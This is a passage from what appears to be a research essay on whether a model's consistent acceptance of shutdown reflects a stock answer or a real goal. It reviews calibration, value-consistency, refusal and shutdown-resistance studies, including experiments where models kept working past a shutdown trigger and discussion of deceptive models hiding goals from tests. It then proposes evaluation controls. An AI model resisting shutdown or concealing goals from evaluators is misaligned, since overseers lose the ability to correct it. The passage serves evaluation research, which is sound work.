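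Ding didn't test base models, so the results can't show that post-training caused the overconfidence. They do show that high agreement can be weak evidence of correctness in models people use. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that agreement is an unreliable sign of correctness for AI agents too, and credits earlier work with that finding. For example, it cites Bahuguna's (2026) result that majority voting lowers small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. This happens when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, so taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

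### Cases where post-training improved calibration

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. For *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests into categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They measured calibration on 500 commands to a voice assistant. Among eight pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model was worse calibrated in five and better calibrated in three. Calibration error fell sharply for two Qwen2.5 models, from 22 points to 8.5 for the 3-billion-parameter version and from 17 to 7 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

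The same 7-billion-parameter pair showed the opposite result on exam questions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found that post-training raised calibration error on MMLU from 4 points to 21. Across three pairs of models and three benchmarks, post-training worsened calibration based on answer probabilities in all nine comparisons, but it improved the calibration of the confidence the models stated when asked in six of them.

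The two studies may differ because of how well the base models understood the task. Ganesh and colleagues gave them instructions and a list of categories but no worked examples, while Nakkiran and colleagues included five examples in every prompt. A base model that hasn't picked up the required format can be badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to what it has learned, and post-training would fix that. Ganesh and colleagues also used the probability of a single answer at temperature 0, not agreement across samples, and they warn that their measure is sensitive to the length of the category's name. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that every post-trained model is overconfident. An evaluator has to check each model on each task, which requires an answer key.

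### Training a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li tried to make wrong answers easier to detect by changing the model. They had noticed that about 12% of a post-trained Llama 3 model's wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions were identical in all ten samples. Semantic entropy can't flag these errors.

Three models were fine-tuned to give more varied answers. One method used training data that paired each question with several phrasings of the correct answer. The other used DPO to train models to prefer a list of differently worded correct answers over a repetitive list. Both methods encouraged variety only in wording, but wrong answers also became more varied in meaning, and more so than right answers did. One possible reason is that a model can reword a fact it has learned well without changing it, whereas rewording a guess can easily produce a different guess.

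The researchers set the entropy threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed as reliable, then measured the share of wrong answers that also passed. Fine-tuning on varied phrasings cut that share from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google users and from 30.3% to 22.4% on the reading-comprehension questions.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the variety. Ordinary fine-tuning with one answer per question sometimes worked as well or better. For Mistral on reading comprehension, it raised the detection score from 70.8% to 74.9%, while fine-tuning on varied phrasings reached only 71.0%. Fine-tuning on varied phrasings also lowered Llama's trivia accuracy from 69% to 61%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it further, to 56%, and the DPO method left it unchanged.

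A shutdown check that used this approach would test the fine-tuned model instead of the original, which is the one the evaluator wants to assess. Li, Dai and Li report that a fine-tuned model's entropy can also help predict errors in the original model's answers, which partly solves the problem for factual questions. But they could confirm this only because they knew which of the original model's answers were wrong.

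### Questions with no answer key

Measuring calibration requires knowing the truth. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, notes that a model can't tell on its own whether its sampled answers are correct, so that information has to come from outside. Nobody can yet supply it for a model's goals. An evaluator can order a model to shut down and watch what it does, which gives partial ground truth about its behavior under those conditions, but even if the model complies, the test doesn't show why.

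Calibration also requires many cases. A trivia benchmark contains thousands of questions, enough to measure how often answers with 90% agreement are correct. Doing the same for shutdown would require many models that each answer yes 90% of the time and whose goals are already known, but the evaluator usually has only one model.

Agreement about goals may also be weaker evidence than the comparison with facts suggests. A base model's agreement on factual questions is meaningful because the facts are in its pretraining text, and the loss penalizes the model for misjudging them. That text can't contain the truth about goals the model will acquire later, in post-training. If a base model's answers split 60–40 on whether it would accept shutdown, the split mostly reflects how people write about AI. Post-training often weakens the link between agreement and truth that pretraining created for facts,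 but there is no reason to think pretraining created such a link for goals.

In another way, the comparison is too harsh, because while repeating "Toronto" fifty times is no evidence about Canada, ten "yes" answers to a question about shutdown are at least good evidence of what the model will say to the same prompt next time.

If the evaluator goes further and infers the wrong goal from the yeses, nothing in the samples will reveal the mistake. Ding could see that GPT-4.1's agreement was a poor guide only because GPQA comes with an answer key. Without the key, Ding would have seen only that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than the smaller model's did, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that GPT-4.1 was the more reliable of the two.

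## What repeated tests of values, refusals and shutdown have found

Evaluators have no known correct answers for a model's goals, but they can check whether an answer that is consistent across repeated samples of one prompt stays the same when the prompt changes. This requires both repeated sampling and varied prompts, and most tests of values, refusals and shutdown do only one of the two. Some repeat one prompt and change only the random seed, the number that starts the decoder's random draws. Others change the framing (the question's wording, context or format) but draw few independent answers to each version.

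### What a new seed cannot reveal

Suppose a model says yes to framing $f$ of a question with probability $p_f$. Count yes as 1 and no as 0, pick a framing at random and draw one answer. The variance of that answer has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{answer})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[p_f(1-p_f)\big]}_{\text{within framings}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_f(p_f)}_{\text{between framings}}$$

Repeating one prompt with new seeds measures only the variation within that framing. A hypothetical model might say yes 97% of the time to five framings of a shutdown question and 3% of the time to five others. Ten samples of any one framing would be unanimous about three-quarters of the time. But the variance within framings would be only 0.029, while the variance between them would be 0.221, or 88% of the total. Another thousand samples of one prompt would give a more precise yes-rate for that prompt but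 would not measure the variance between framings.

A test that varies only the random seed can support a claim only about the prompt it used. To support a claim about the model's disposition, an evaluator also has to vary the framing. Choosing framings that would distinguish a goal from a stock answer is a further problem.

### Values across wordings and formats

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran an early test of how framing affects models' answers. They used about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and up to four languages. For multiple choice, they read the probability of each option directly, so they didn't need repeated samples.

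Earlier studies, mostly of smaller models, had found a lot of inconsistency. But Moore and colleagues found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions, or more so.

Post-training mostly made the models less consistent, especially across related questions. On the researchers' scale, a model scores 0 if its answer probabilities are the same on every question about a topic, and about 0.46 if it switches completely from one of two options to the other. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 across topics and the post-trained version 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people. Post-training made the model more consistent on women's rights, where its score fell from about 0.1 to 0, but less consistent on euthanasia, where its score rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

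This can happen even if post-training makes a model's answers more alike, because the scale compares probabilities. A base model that stays near 50–50 on every question looks very consistent. It can go from 60% support to 40%, which changes its favorite answer, and still score far below the maximum of 0.46. If post-training pushes each answer close to certainty, a change of favorite produces a score near that maximum. The same training could then raise agreement among repeated answers to each question while lowering agreement between questions. This is only a possible explanation, because the score doesn't separate a model's certainty from its reversals. Some reversals may also be reasonable, since one can think euthanasia immoral without wanting to ban it.

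Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, come closest to testing whether models that answer consistently across repeated samples also answer consistently across framings, because they measured both in the same models. They tested base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

In the short format, the model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The dataset lists the values behind each action, and an algorithm designed to rate players in team games used the choices to calculate how strongly the model favored each of 301 values. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for its highest-priority values. GPT-4o identified the value behind each argument, and each value's average position among the arguments determined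 its rank.

Nair and Wang measured agreement among repeated samples by drawing ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and comparing the value rankings. This agreement generally rose after post-training. Agreement between the short and long formats also rose modestly but remained weak. Post-training increased agreement between long answers of different lengths on the everyday dilemmas, but had inconsistent effects on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation.

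So in these models the two kinds of agreement tended to rise together, but the gain across formats was smaller and less dependable. Some of that gain may not reflect steadier values at all. Random variation in each measurement hides part of the true correlation between them. If the errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations between repeated measurements in each format. Suppose the true correlation between a model's short-form and long-form values is 0.5 both before and after post-training, while the correlation between repeats rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in both formats. The observed correlation would double, from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the underlying values became no more alike.

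The weak link between short and long answers could also come partly from the methods, since values are inferred from choices in short answers and from the order of arguments in long ones. Comparing long answers of different lengths avoids this problem, and five-argument answers still agreed less with the ten- and twenty-argument answers than those two did with each other.

An evaluator who gets ten yeses from ten samples would want to know whether the prompts with the most agreement are also the ones whose answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Neither study tested this prompt by prompt.

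### Improving one option step by step

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests a 2025 claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes reveal coherent values, which become more coherent as models grow more capable. Ajayi and colleagues changed the content of a choice in a controlled way, reasoning that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

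They started with outcome statements from Mazeika's study. For each statement, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single property, which produced a ladder of seven statements. The example in the instructions was a generator whose quality ranged from poor to excellent. Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked that each ladder ran clearly from worst to best. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

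The model then compared each of the seven versions of a statement on a ladder with the same 30 comparison statements, saying which state of the world it would prefer. Each pair had 20 trials at temperature 0, ten in each order. This gave a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and comparison statement. The researchers counted a curve as a pass if the win rate never fell as the statement improved. With 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, each model produced 3,000 curves.

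Across 16 models and settings, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed. The table shows the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves passed, reasoning off | Curves passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
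| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

When the models directly compared two versions of a statement from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. Yet many of them would choose a statement over an outside alternative and then reject an improved version of that statement. The larger GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini in both settings. Reasoning helped five of the six models, by as much as 33 percentage points, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

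The average pass rate makes the models look more erratic than they were, because a curve fails if it dips even once. If each of the six steps keeps the right order with the same independent probability, a 59.5% pass rate corresponds to about 92% per step. Most curves also stayed close to a steady trend, with an average fit ($R^2$) of 0.93. The choices usually moved in the right direction, but less reliably than one would expect from a model with a single clear scale of values. Similarly, Chawla and colleagues found that one noisy ranking couldn't explain models' choices.

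Ajayi and colleagues observe that the models chose firmly on each pair, with win rates near 0 or 1, even though these choices were inconsistent along the ladder. The firmness is mostly a product of the test, so the results don't clearly show a gap between agreement within a prompt and agreement across framings. At temperature 0, ten repeats of an identical prompt will nearly always give the same answer, so each pair effectively has closer to two samples, one for each order, than 20. The study can show that a model's choice on one pair is an imperfect guide to its choice on a slightly different pair, but not how steady either choice would be under ordinary sampling.

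The pass rule also favors models whose answers never change. If a model always picked whichever option came first, the win rate would be exactly 50% at every step of every ladder. Its curves would all be flat, and because a flat curve never falls, the model would score 100%. Flat curves may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer. Its average win rate hardly changed from the worst versions to the best, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish a stock answer from a sensible fixed preference, as when a model might prefer an end to a war over any generator, however good.

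The same rule probably explains much of the lowest score. GLM-4.5 Base passed on only 10.1% of its curves, while the post-trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid passed on 79.5% with reasoning off. The researchers scored the base model by its answer probabilities, which can dip slightly at any step. A post-trained model answering at temperature 0 mostly repeats itself, which produces ties, and ties pass. The base model's curves also followed a steady trend more closely than those of all but one other configuration, so the gap in pass rates is weak evidence that post-training made the model's values coherent.

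The study's results by topic are also less reliable than they look, because some topics had very few ladders. Models were least consistent on religion, which had one ladder, and personal freedom, which had three. This may be because people's writing on those subjects contains real disagreement, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest.

### Refusals that change with the seed

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports plenty of disagreement between refusal decisions on the same prompts. If homogenization removed disagreement everywhere, we would expect these decisions to agree, because companies train models heavily to refuse harmful requests and refusals are easier to classify than preferences.

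Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times in the same wording, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had answers with different labels.

The table shows the share of requests that drew more than one label across the five seeds at each temperature.

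| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These flip rates depend on how many answers the evaluator samples per request. If 5% of the answers to a request would get an unusual label, a set of five answers has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 20 has about a 64% chance. Flip rates are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same number of answers per request.

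Larsen also estimated how often a single answer would mislead an evaluator. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer differed from the most common label 7.5% of the time when the comparison pooled all temperatures. When each temperature was analyzed separately, the error rate rose from 1.3% at temperature 0 to 9.7% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three answers at temperature 1 cut it to 5.2%. The true error rates are probably somewhat higher, because each answer helped decide the majority that Larsen checked it against.

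Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds at temperature 0 for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama, this happened on one request out of 643. Larsen had a second judge label the answers of Llama and Qwen 2.5. Counting only answers on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this filter may also have removed real borderline cases. Merging partial compliance with refusal lowered the average flip rate for all four models from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips were between partial compliance and refusal.

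The remaining disagreement varied by subject. On requests for copyrighted text, the most common label covered only 57% of answers on average, and 89% of these requests fell below Larsen's threshold for stability. On requests about self-harm, the most common label covered 99% of answers on average, and no requests fell below the threshold. Larsen assigned these categories by keyword, and the self-harm group has only 15 requests, but the gap is very large. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful. If so, homogenization depends on how consistently training favored one answer, and an evaluator can't assume that a model that refuses consistently on one subject will do so on another.

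Larsen did not test base models, so the results don't show how much disagreement post-training had already removed. The four models are also small by current standards.

Larsen never reworded the requests, so a consistent refusal in this study is evidence only about that exact text. In an exploratory result, requests containing obvious trigger words, such as "bomb" or "hack", drew somewhat more consistent answers, which suggests that wording might matter. The model may have recognized those requests as clearly harmful, or the words themselves may have set off a stock refusal. Running more seeds would not show which explanation is right.

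### How much of a model's error varies from run to run

Some researchers have drawn broader conclusions about misalignment from variation between seeds. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems that go wrong will do so by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

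Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

The measure ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its average answer is right and all the error comes from variation among its answers. For a whole set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

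For a single question with two possible answers, the measure turns out to be very simple. One of the scoring rules that the researchers used, the Brier score, counts each wrong answer as an error of 2 and each right answer as 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{error}=2(1-p),\qquad \text{bias}^2=2(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=2p(1-p)$$

and the error-incoherence is just $p$. The table applies this to a question about shutdown, treating acceptance as the right answer.

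| Share of answers accepting shutdown | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would want to survive. The team drew at least 30 samples per question. They changed only the seed for the safety questions, but also changed the worked examples in the prompt for the knowledge questions.

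Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. More of a model's error came from variance on questions that made it reason longer and on tasks where it took more actions. Critics pointed out that this rise might be unsurprising, since harder tasks produce more mistakes of every kind. The researchers also split each question's samples into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence with about the same accuracy, which difficulty alone can't explain because both halves answered the same question.

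The effect of model size, by contrast, varied with question difficulty. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. In a blog post on the work, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues' finding on reasoning length seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' result that reasoning usually made choices more consistent, but the two studies measured different things. Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on and off and measured consistency across changed statements. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of models that were already reasoning. When they deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So an evaluator can't predict whether a model's answers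 will agree more or less just from knowing that it reasons.

The paper's clearest illustration is a question about disconnection with two possible answers, A and B. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between them on almost every new sample, though only the seed had changed. The researchers chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical. But post-training had evidently not given the model a stock answer to it, at least when the model reasoned first. An evaluator who asked once would have recorded A or B more or less by chance. If the split was even, five samples would all have agreed only about 6% of the time.

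The earlier calculation showed that this kind of split is more informative than agreement in a shutdown check. But the model may still have an aim that bears on disconnection. The two options may have put two of its aims in conflict, or the question may have left out facts its answer depends on.

### A fixed answer counts as coherent

Critics objected that, by this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every input. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's results with it.

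Error-incoherence is still sensible to calculate if you want to know whether running a model again would fix its mistakes. But a low value can't be evidence of a goal if a broken model gets the lowest possible value.

Homogenization can lower a model's error-incoherence without giving it any new aim. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 60% of its answers, so that its error-incoherence is 0.4. If post-training raises that share to 97%, its error-incoherence falls to 0.03. Hägele and colleagues associate errors dominated by bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but in this example post-training only made the model's most common answer more common.

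The measure also leaves out the most important case for a shutdown check, in which a model accepts shutdown ten times out of ten. Those responses contain no error to divide into bias and variance. The researchers later clarified that error-incoherence is separate from both the amount of error and the consistency of a model's successes. A model that resists shutdown once in a thousand conversations has an error-incoherence of 0.999, but this figure doesn't measure how much damage that one case might do.

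Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed that the paper assumes there are no deceptive models, which hide a goal while appearing to cooperate. Such a model would consistently reach an outcome that nobody intended, so its failures would count as bias. This is true only if the test includes a situation in which the model acts on its goal. A model that accepted shutdown in every test conversation but resisted in some other setting would make no errors during the test. Repeating the same conversations with new seeds wouldn't reveal the resistance, because it depends on how the situation is framed.

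### Shutdown tests with different instructions

Tests that vary the instructions or the task have found large differences in how often models resist shutdown. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop about 13 times as often on one set of software tasks as on another. An evaluator who used only the set with the lower rate could have reported a rate below 1%, no matter how many times they resampled.

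Changing the instructions can reveal even more. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they were told that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. Some found ways to keep answering problems. Adding instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this resistance but didn't always eliminate it.

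According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind followed this up with three leading models and clearer instructions. When they explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

Changing the stated reason for the shutdown is the more informative test. If the models had resisted because they wanted to keep running, they should have resisted more when told they were about to be wiped and replaced. Instead they stopped resisting, which better fits the explanation that they had been trying to finish the assigned problems and had misjudged which instruction took priority. A hundred more samples of the original prompt would have measured the resistance rate more precisely but would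 not have pointed to this explanation.

Thorstad concludes that the original experiment is weak evidence that models would resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. That seems right, although the follow-up covered only three models and one kind of task. Thorstad also notes that the original task involved no significant harm, so it shows little about what models would do when more is at stake.

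The follow-up is no better as evidence that the models are corrigible. They complied once the instructions were explicit, but so would a model that simply follows the clearest instruction in its prompt.

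## Controls that separate a stock answer from a coherent goal

The coding agent accepted shutdown all ten times, and the evaluator wants to know whether a stock answer or a coherent goal produced its answers. The table lists six controls that can help, in the order an evaluator would run them.

| Control | If the yes is a stock answer | If the yes comes from a coherent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the base model and each training stage | Agreement usually appears during post-training | The same, if the model acquired the goal there |
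| Ask placebo questions | Agreement is often high there too | Agreement there can be high or low |
| Vary the framing | The yes may break down far from the usual wording | The yes holds wherever the facts are the same |
| Change a fact that should matter | The yes stays | The answer changes |
| Read the token probabilities | The odds of a yes barely respond to that fact | The odds respond strongly |
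| Ask for several answers with probabilities | Other answers may get a sizable share | Nearly all the answers accept |

The stock-answer and coherent-goal explanations differ most in their predictions about what happens when a relevant fact changes. The base-model, placebo and framing controls can't show which is right on their own, but they show how much of the agreement needs a special explanation.

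### The base model and each training stage

The evaluator puts the same questions to every saved version of the model. If the base model's answers split 60–40 and the final model answers yes 97% of the time, post-training produced most of the agreement, which is consistent with either a stock answer or a coherent goal. If the developer also publishes the training data, the evaluator can look for near-copies of the reply in the data from the stage where agreement jumped. Finding thousands of them would make a stock answer more likely.

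A base model may not act as an assistant, and prompting it to do so can distort the comparison with post-trained models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave base models three worked questions and answers before each test question, while the post-trained models got only the question, in their usual chat format. They asked for random draws from a stated distribution, such as A with a 70% chance and B with 30%, and collected 200 draws for each distribution. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap.

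| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo 2, an earlier release in the Olmo family, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. To check whether the prompts caused the gap, Jang and colleagues gave both versions of Qwen2.5 the same three-example prompt. The distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.46, so most of the gap came from the weights.

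In a shutdown check, three worked examples of an obliging assistant may be enough to make a base model comply. The examples should therefore have nothing to do with shutdown, and the evaluator should try several sets. This control takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's earlier versions, so only the developer can run it on a closed model.

### Placebo questions

A placebo question gives no reason to prefer one answer, so high agreement on it is a sign of homogenization. Jang and colleagues asked six post-trained models for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 200 times each.

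| Model | Favorite number | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200 identical answers of 47 don't show that it is committed to that number. Ruling out one stock answer can also bring up another. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never did, but it picked 37 in 52% of its answers.

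A placebo should offer as many options as the real question does. GPT-5.4's 11% is eleven times the chance rate, even though it looks varied. A shutdown question has two main answer classes, so a coin flip is a closer match. GPT-4o called heads 85% of the time. At that rate, ten flips would all come up heads about 21% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a fair coin.

An even better control keeps the context the same. The evaluator could give the agent the record of the half-finished database job and ask which of two identical backup servers to use, swapping their order in half of the prompts. If the agent names the same server 97% of the time, a 97% yes-rate on the shutdown question can be explained without a goal. The agent might still have such a goal, since a homogenized model can also have goals.

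Low agreement on placebos doesn't rule out a stock answer either, because training may have taught a fixed reply about shutdown without affecting choices between servers. If earlier versions of the model are available, the evaluator can check when agreement rose on each kind of question. A similar rise on both suggests general narrowing, while a rise on shutdown alone suggests that training taught the model something specific about shutdown, which could be a reply or a goal. Placebos need only a few hundred short answers and work on closed models.

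### Framings instead of seeds

The database example needs framings that differ in more than punctuation. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as people with specified ages, incomes and politics. They tested 100 combinations of question and role 50 times each, and for 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. They then varied the prompts or the temperature and measured how much the entropy of the answers increased, using natural logarithms.

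| What changed between samples | Average increase in entropy |
|---|---|
| Spacing, punctuation and a short prefix | 0.003 |
| Temperature raised from 1 to 1.5 | 0.069 |
| Order of options, phrasing, and where the role description stood | 0.417 |

Cosmetic edits revealed almost nothing beyond what a new seed would have shown. A new framing for the coding agent could involve giving the shutdown order mid-task instead of in a chat, describing shutdown as "stopping the process", or requiring the agent to run the shutdown command itself.

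It is usually better to spend the available calls on many framings than on many draws from each. With $k$ framings and $m$ draws from each, the effective number of samples, meaning the number of independent observations that would carry as much information about the average yes-rate, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between framings. In the earlier hypothetical model, $\rho$ was 0.88. A hundred draws from one framing would then be worth 1.1 independent samples, ten draws from each of ten framings would be worth 11, and one draw from each of a hundred framings would be worth 100.

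If a model answers yes under every framing, that rules out only a stock answer limited to certain framings. Post-training can spread a preference to subjects outside the training data, as it did in Dierking and colleagues' models, and a stock answer might spread just as widely. A model that answers yes under only some framings isn't necessarily giving a stock answer, because rewording can change the facts. For example, an order to "terminate permanently" differs from an order to pause, and a model with a coherent goal might reasonably treat them differently. People need to check that the framings are equivalent, and their time will usually cost more than the model calls.

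### Changing a fact that should matter

The relevant-change test alters one fact that should change the answer if the model aims to support authorized shutdown. The test pairs each relevant change with an irrelevant one that edits the same part of the prompt by about the same amount but should not affect the answer.

| Fact | Relevant change | Irrelevant partner |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the order | A customer replaces the head of infrastructure | A deputy with the same authority replaces the head of infrastructure |
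| How it arrived | The order is in a file the agent is reading, not in the operator's channel | The order arrives through the operator's other official channel |
| Whether it still stands | A later message withdraws the order | A later message withdraws a lunch invitation |
| Which agent it names | The order names an agent on another project | The order gives this agent's ID number instead of its name |

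Without the paired irrelevant changes, an evaluator couldn't tell a model that tracks authority from one that changes its answer whenever the prompt changes. It also helps to reverse half of the relevant changes, so that an order the agent should ignore becomes one it should obey. A model that has merely become suspicious of unusual messages will then fail on about half of the relevant changes.

Before testing the model, the evaluator should confirm that each change is labeled correctly. Ajayi and colleagues offer a useful example in how they audited their ladders of improving statements. For each step up a ladder, they asked GPT-5.5 ten times for the strongest arguments that the step was a real improvement and that it was ambiguous, along with a verdict. They also had GPT-5.5 compare every pair of statements in both orders, and dropped ladders on which its choices matched the intended order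 less than 95% of the time. A shutdown test could put the same two-sided question to people or to a model from a different developer. The judge shouldn't be the model under test, because any confusion about authority would then affect both the labels and the results.

Testing forty changes takes only 400 answers, with five for each original version and five for each changed version. Ajayi and colleagues asked a much broader question about values, and their design needed 4,200 calls for each ladder and about 420,000 in all.

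### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator writes five versions of each row in the table, giving 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant changes. An answer counts as flipped if most of the five answers fall into a different class after the change. The numbers below are invented.

| Pattern | Relevant changes that flip the answer | Irrelevant changes that flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stock answer | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
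| Coherent goal | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sensitivity to wording | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With 1 flip in 20 and none in 20, the agent says yes almost regardless of who gives the order or whether it still stands. The simplest explanation is a stock answer, provided that the agent noticed the changes. But the agent might have a different goal, such as safety, and stop for anyone because it treats stopping as the safe choice whenever there is doubt. The evaluator can test this by changing a fact that matters to that goal, for example by adding a warning that stopping now would leave the database unreadable. An agent that stops for safety should at least raise the problem, whereas a stock yes would probably stay the same.

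When relevant changes flip the answer 9 times and irrelevant changes flip it 8 times, the answer depends on the wording, and the ten original yeses were partly due to how the prompt happened to be worded. If both kinds of change were equally likely to flip the answer, relevant changes would account for at least 9 of the 17 flips half the time. This pattern is evidence against both a reliable stock answer and a coherent goal, at least in the situations tested.

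With 17 flips from the 20 relevant changes and 1 from the 20 irrelevant ones, the answer depends on the facts it should. If both kinds of change were equally likely to flip the answer, a split this lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. That calculation treats all 40 changes as independent, which they probably aren't, because a model that understands one version of the withdrawn order will probably understand the other four. If the five versions of each fact always flip together, the evaluator effectively has only four relevant and four irrelevant changes, and even a perfect result would occur by chance once in 70 tries. Adding more facts is therefore more useful than adding more versions of the same fact.

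The totals can also hide which facts had an effect. Suppose 10 of the 20 relevant changes flip the answer, and all ten involve orders that have been withdrawn or that name another agent. A model that obeys any current order addressed to it, regardless of who sent it, would produce this result. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that reads untrusted files.

Even 17 out of 20 shows only that the answer depends on these facts, not why. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with a 70% chance and B with 30%, it chose A 200 times out of 200. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B 200 times out of 200. The model responded correctly to a relevant fact, but its answers were completely homogenized and did not follow the prompt. Similarly, an agent could have learned a conditional stock answer, such as accepting orders from operators and declining those from customers. A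 goal should also guide the agent in situations that its training is unlikely to have covered, such as when an operator's authority expires halfway through the job. Including such situations makes memorized rules a less plausible explanation.

### Token probabilities

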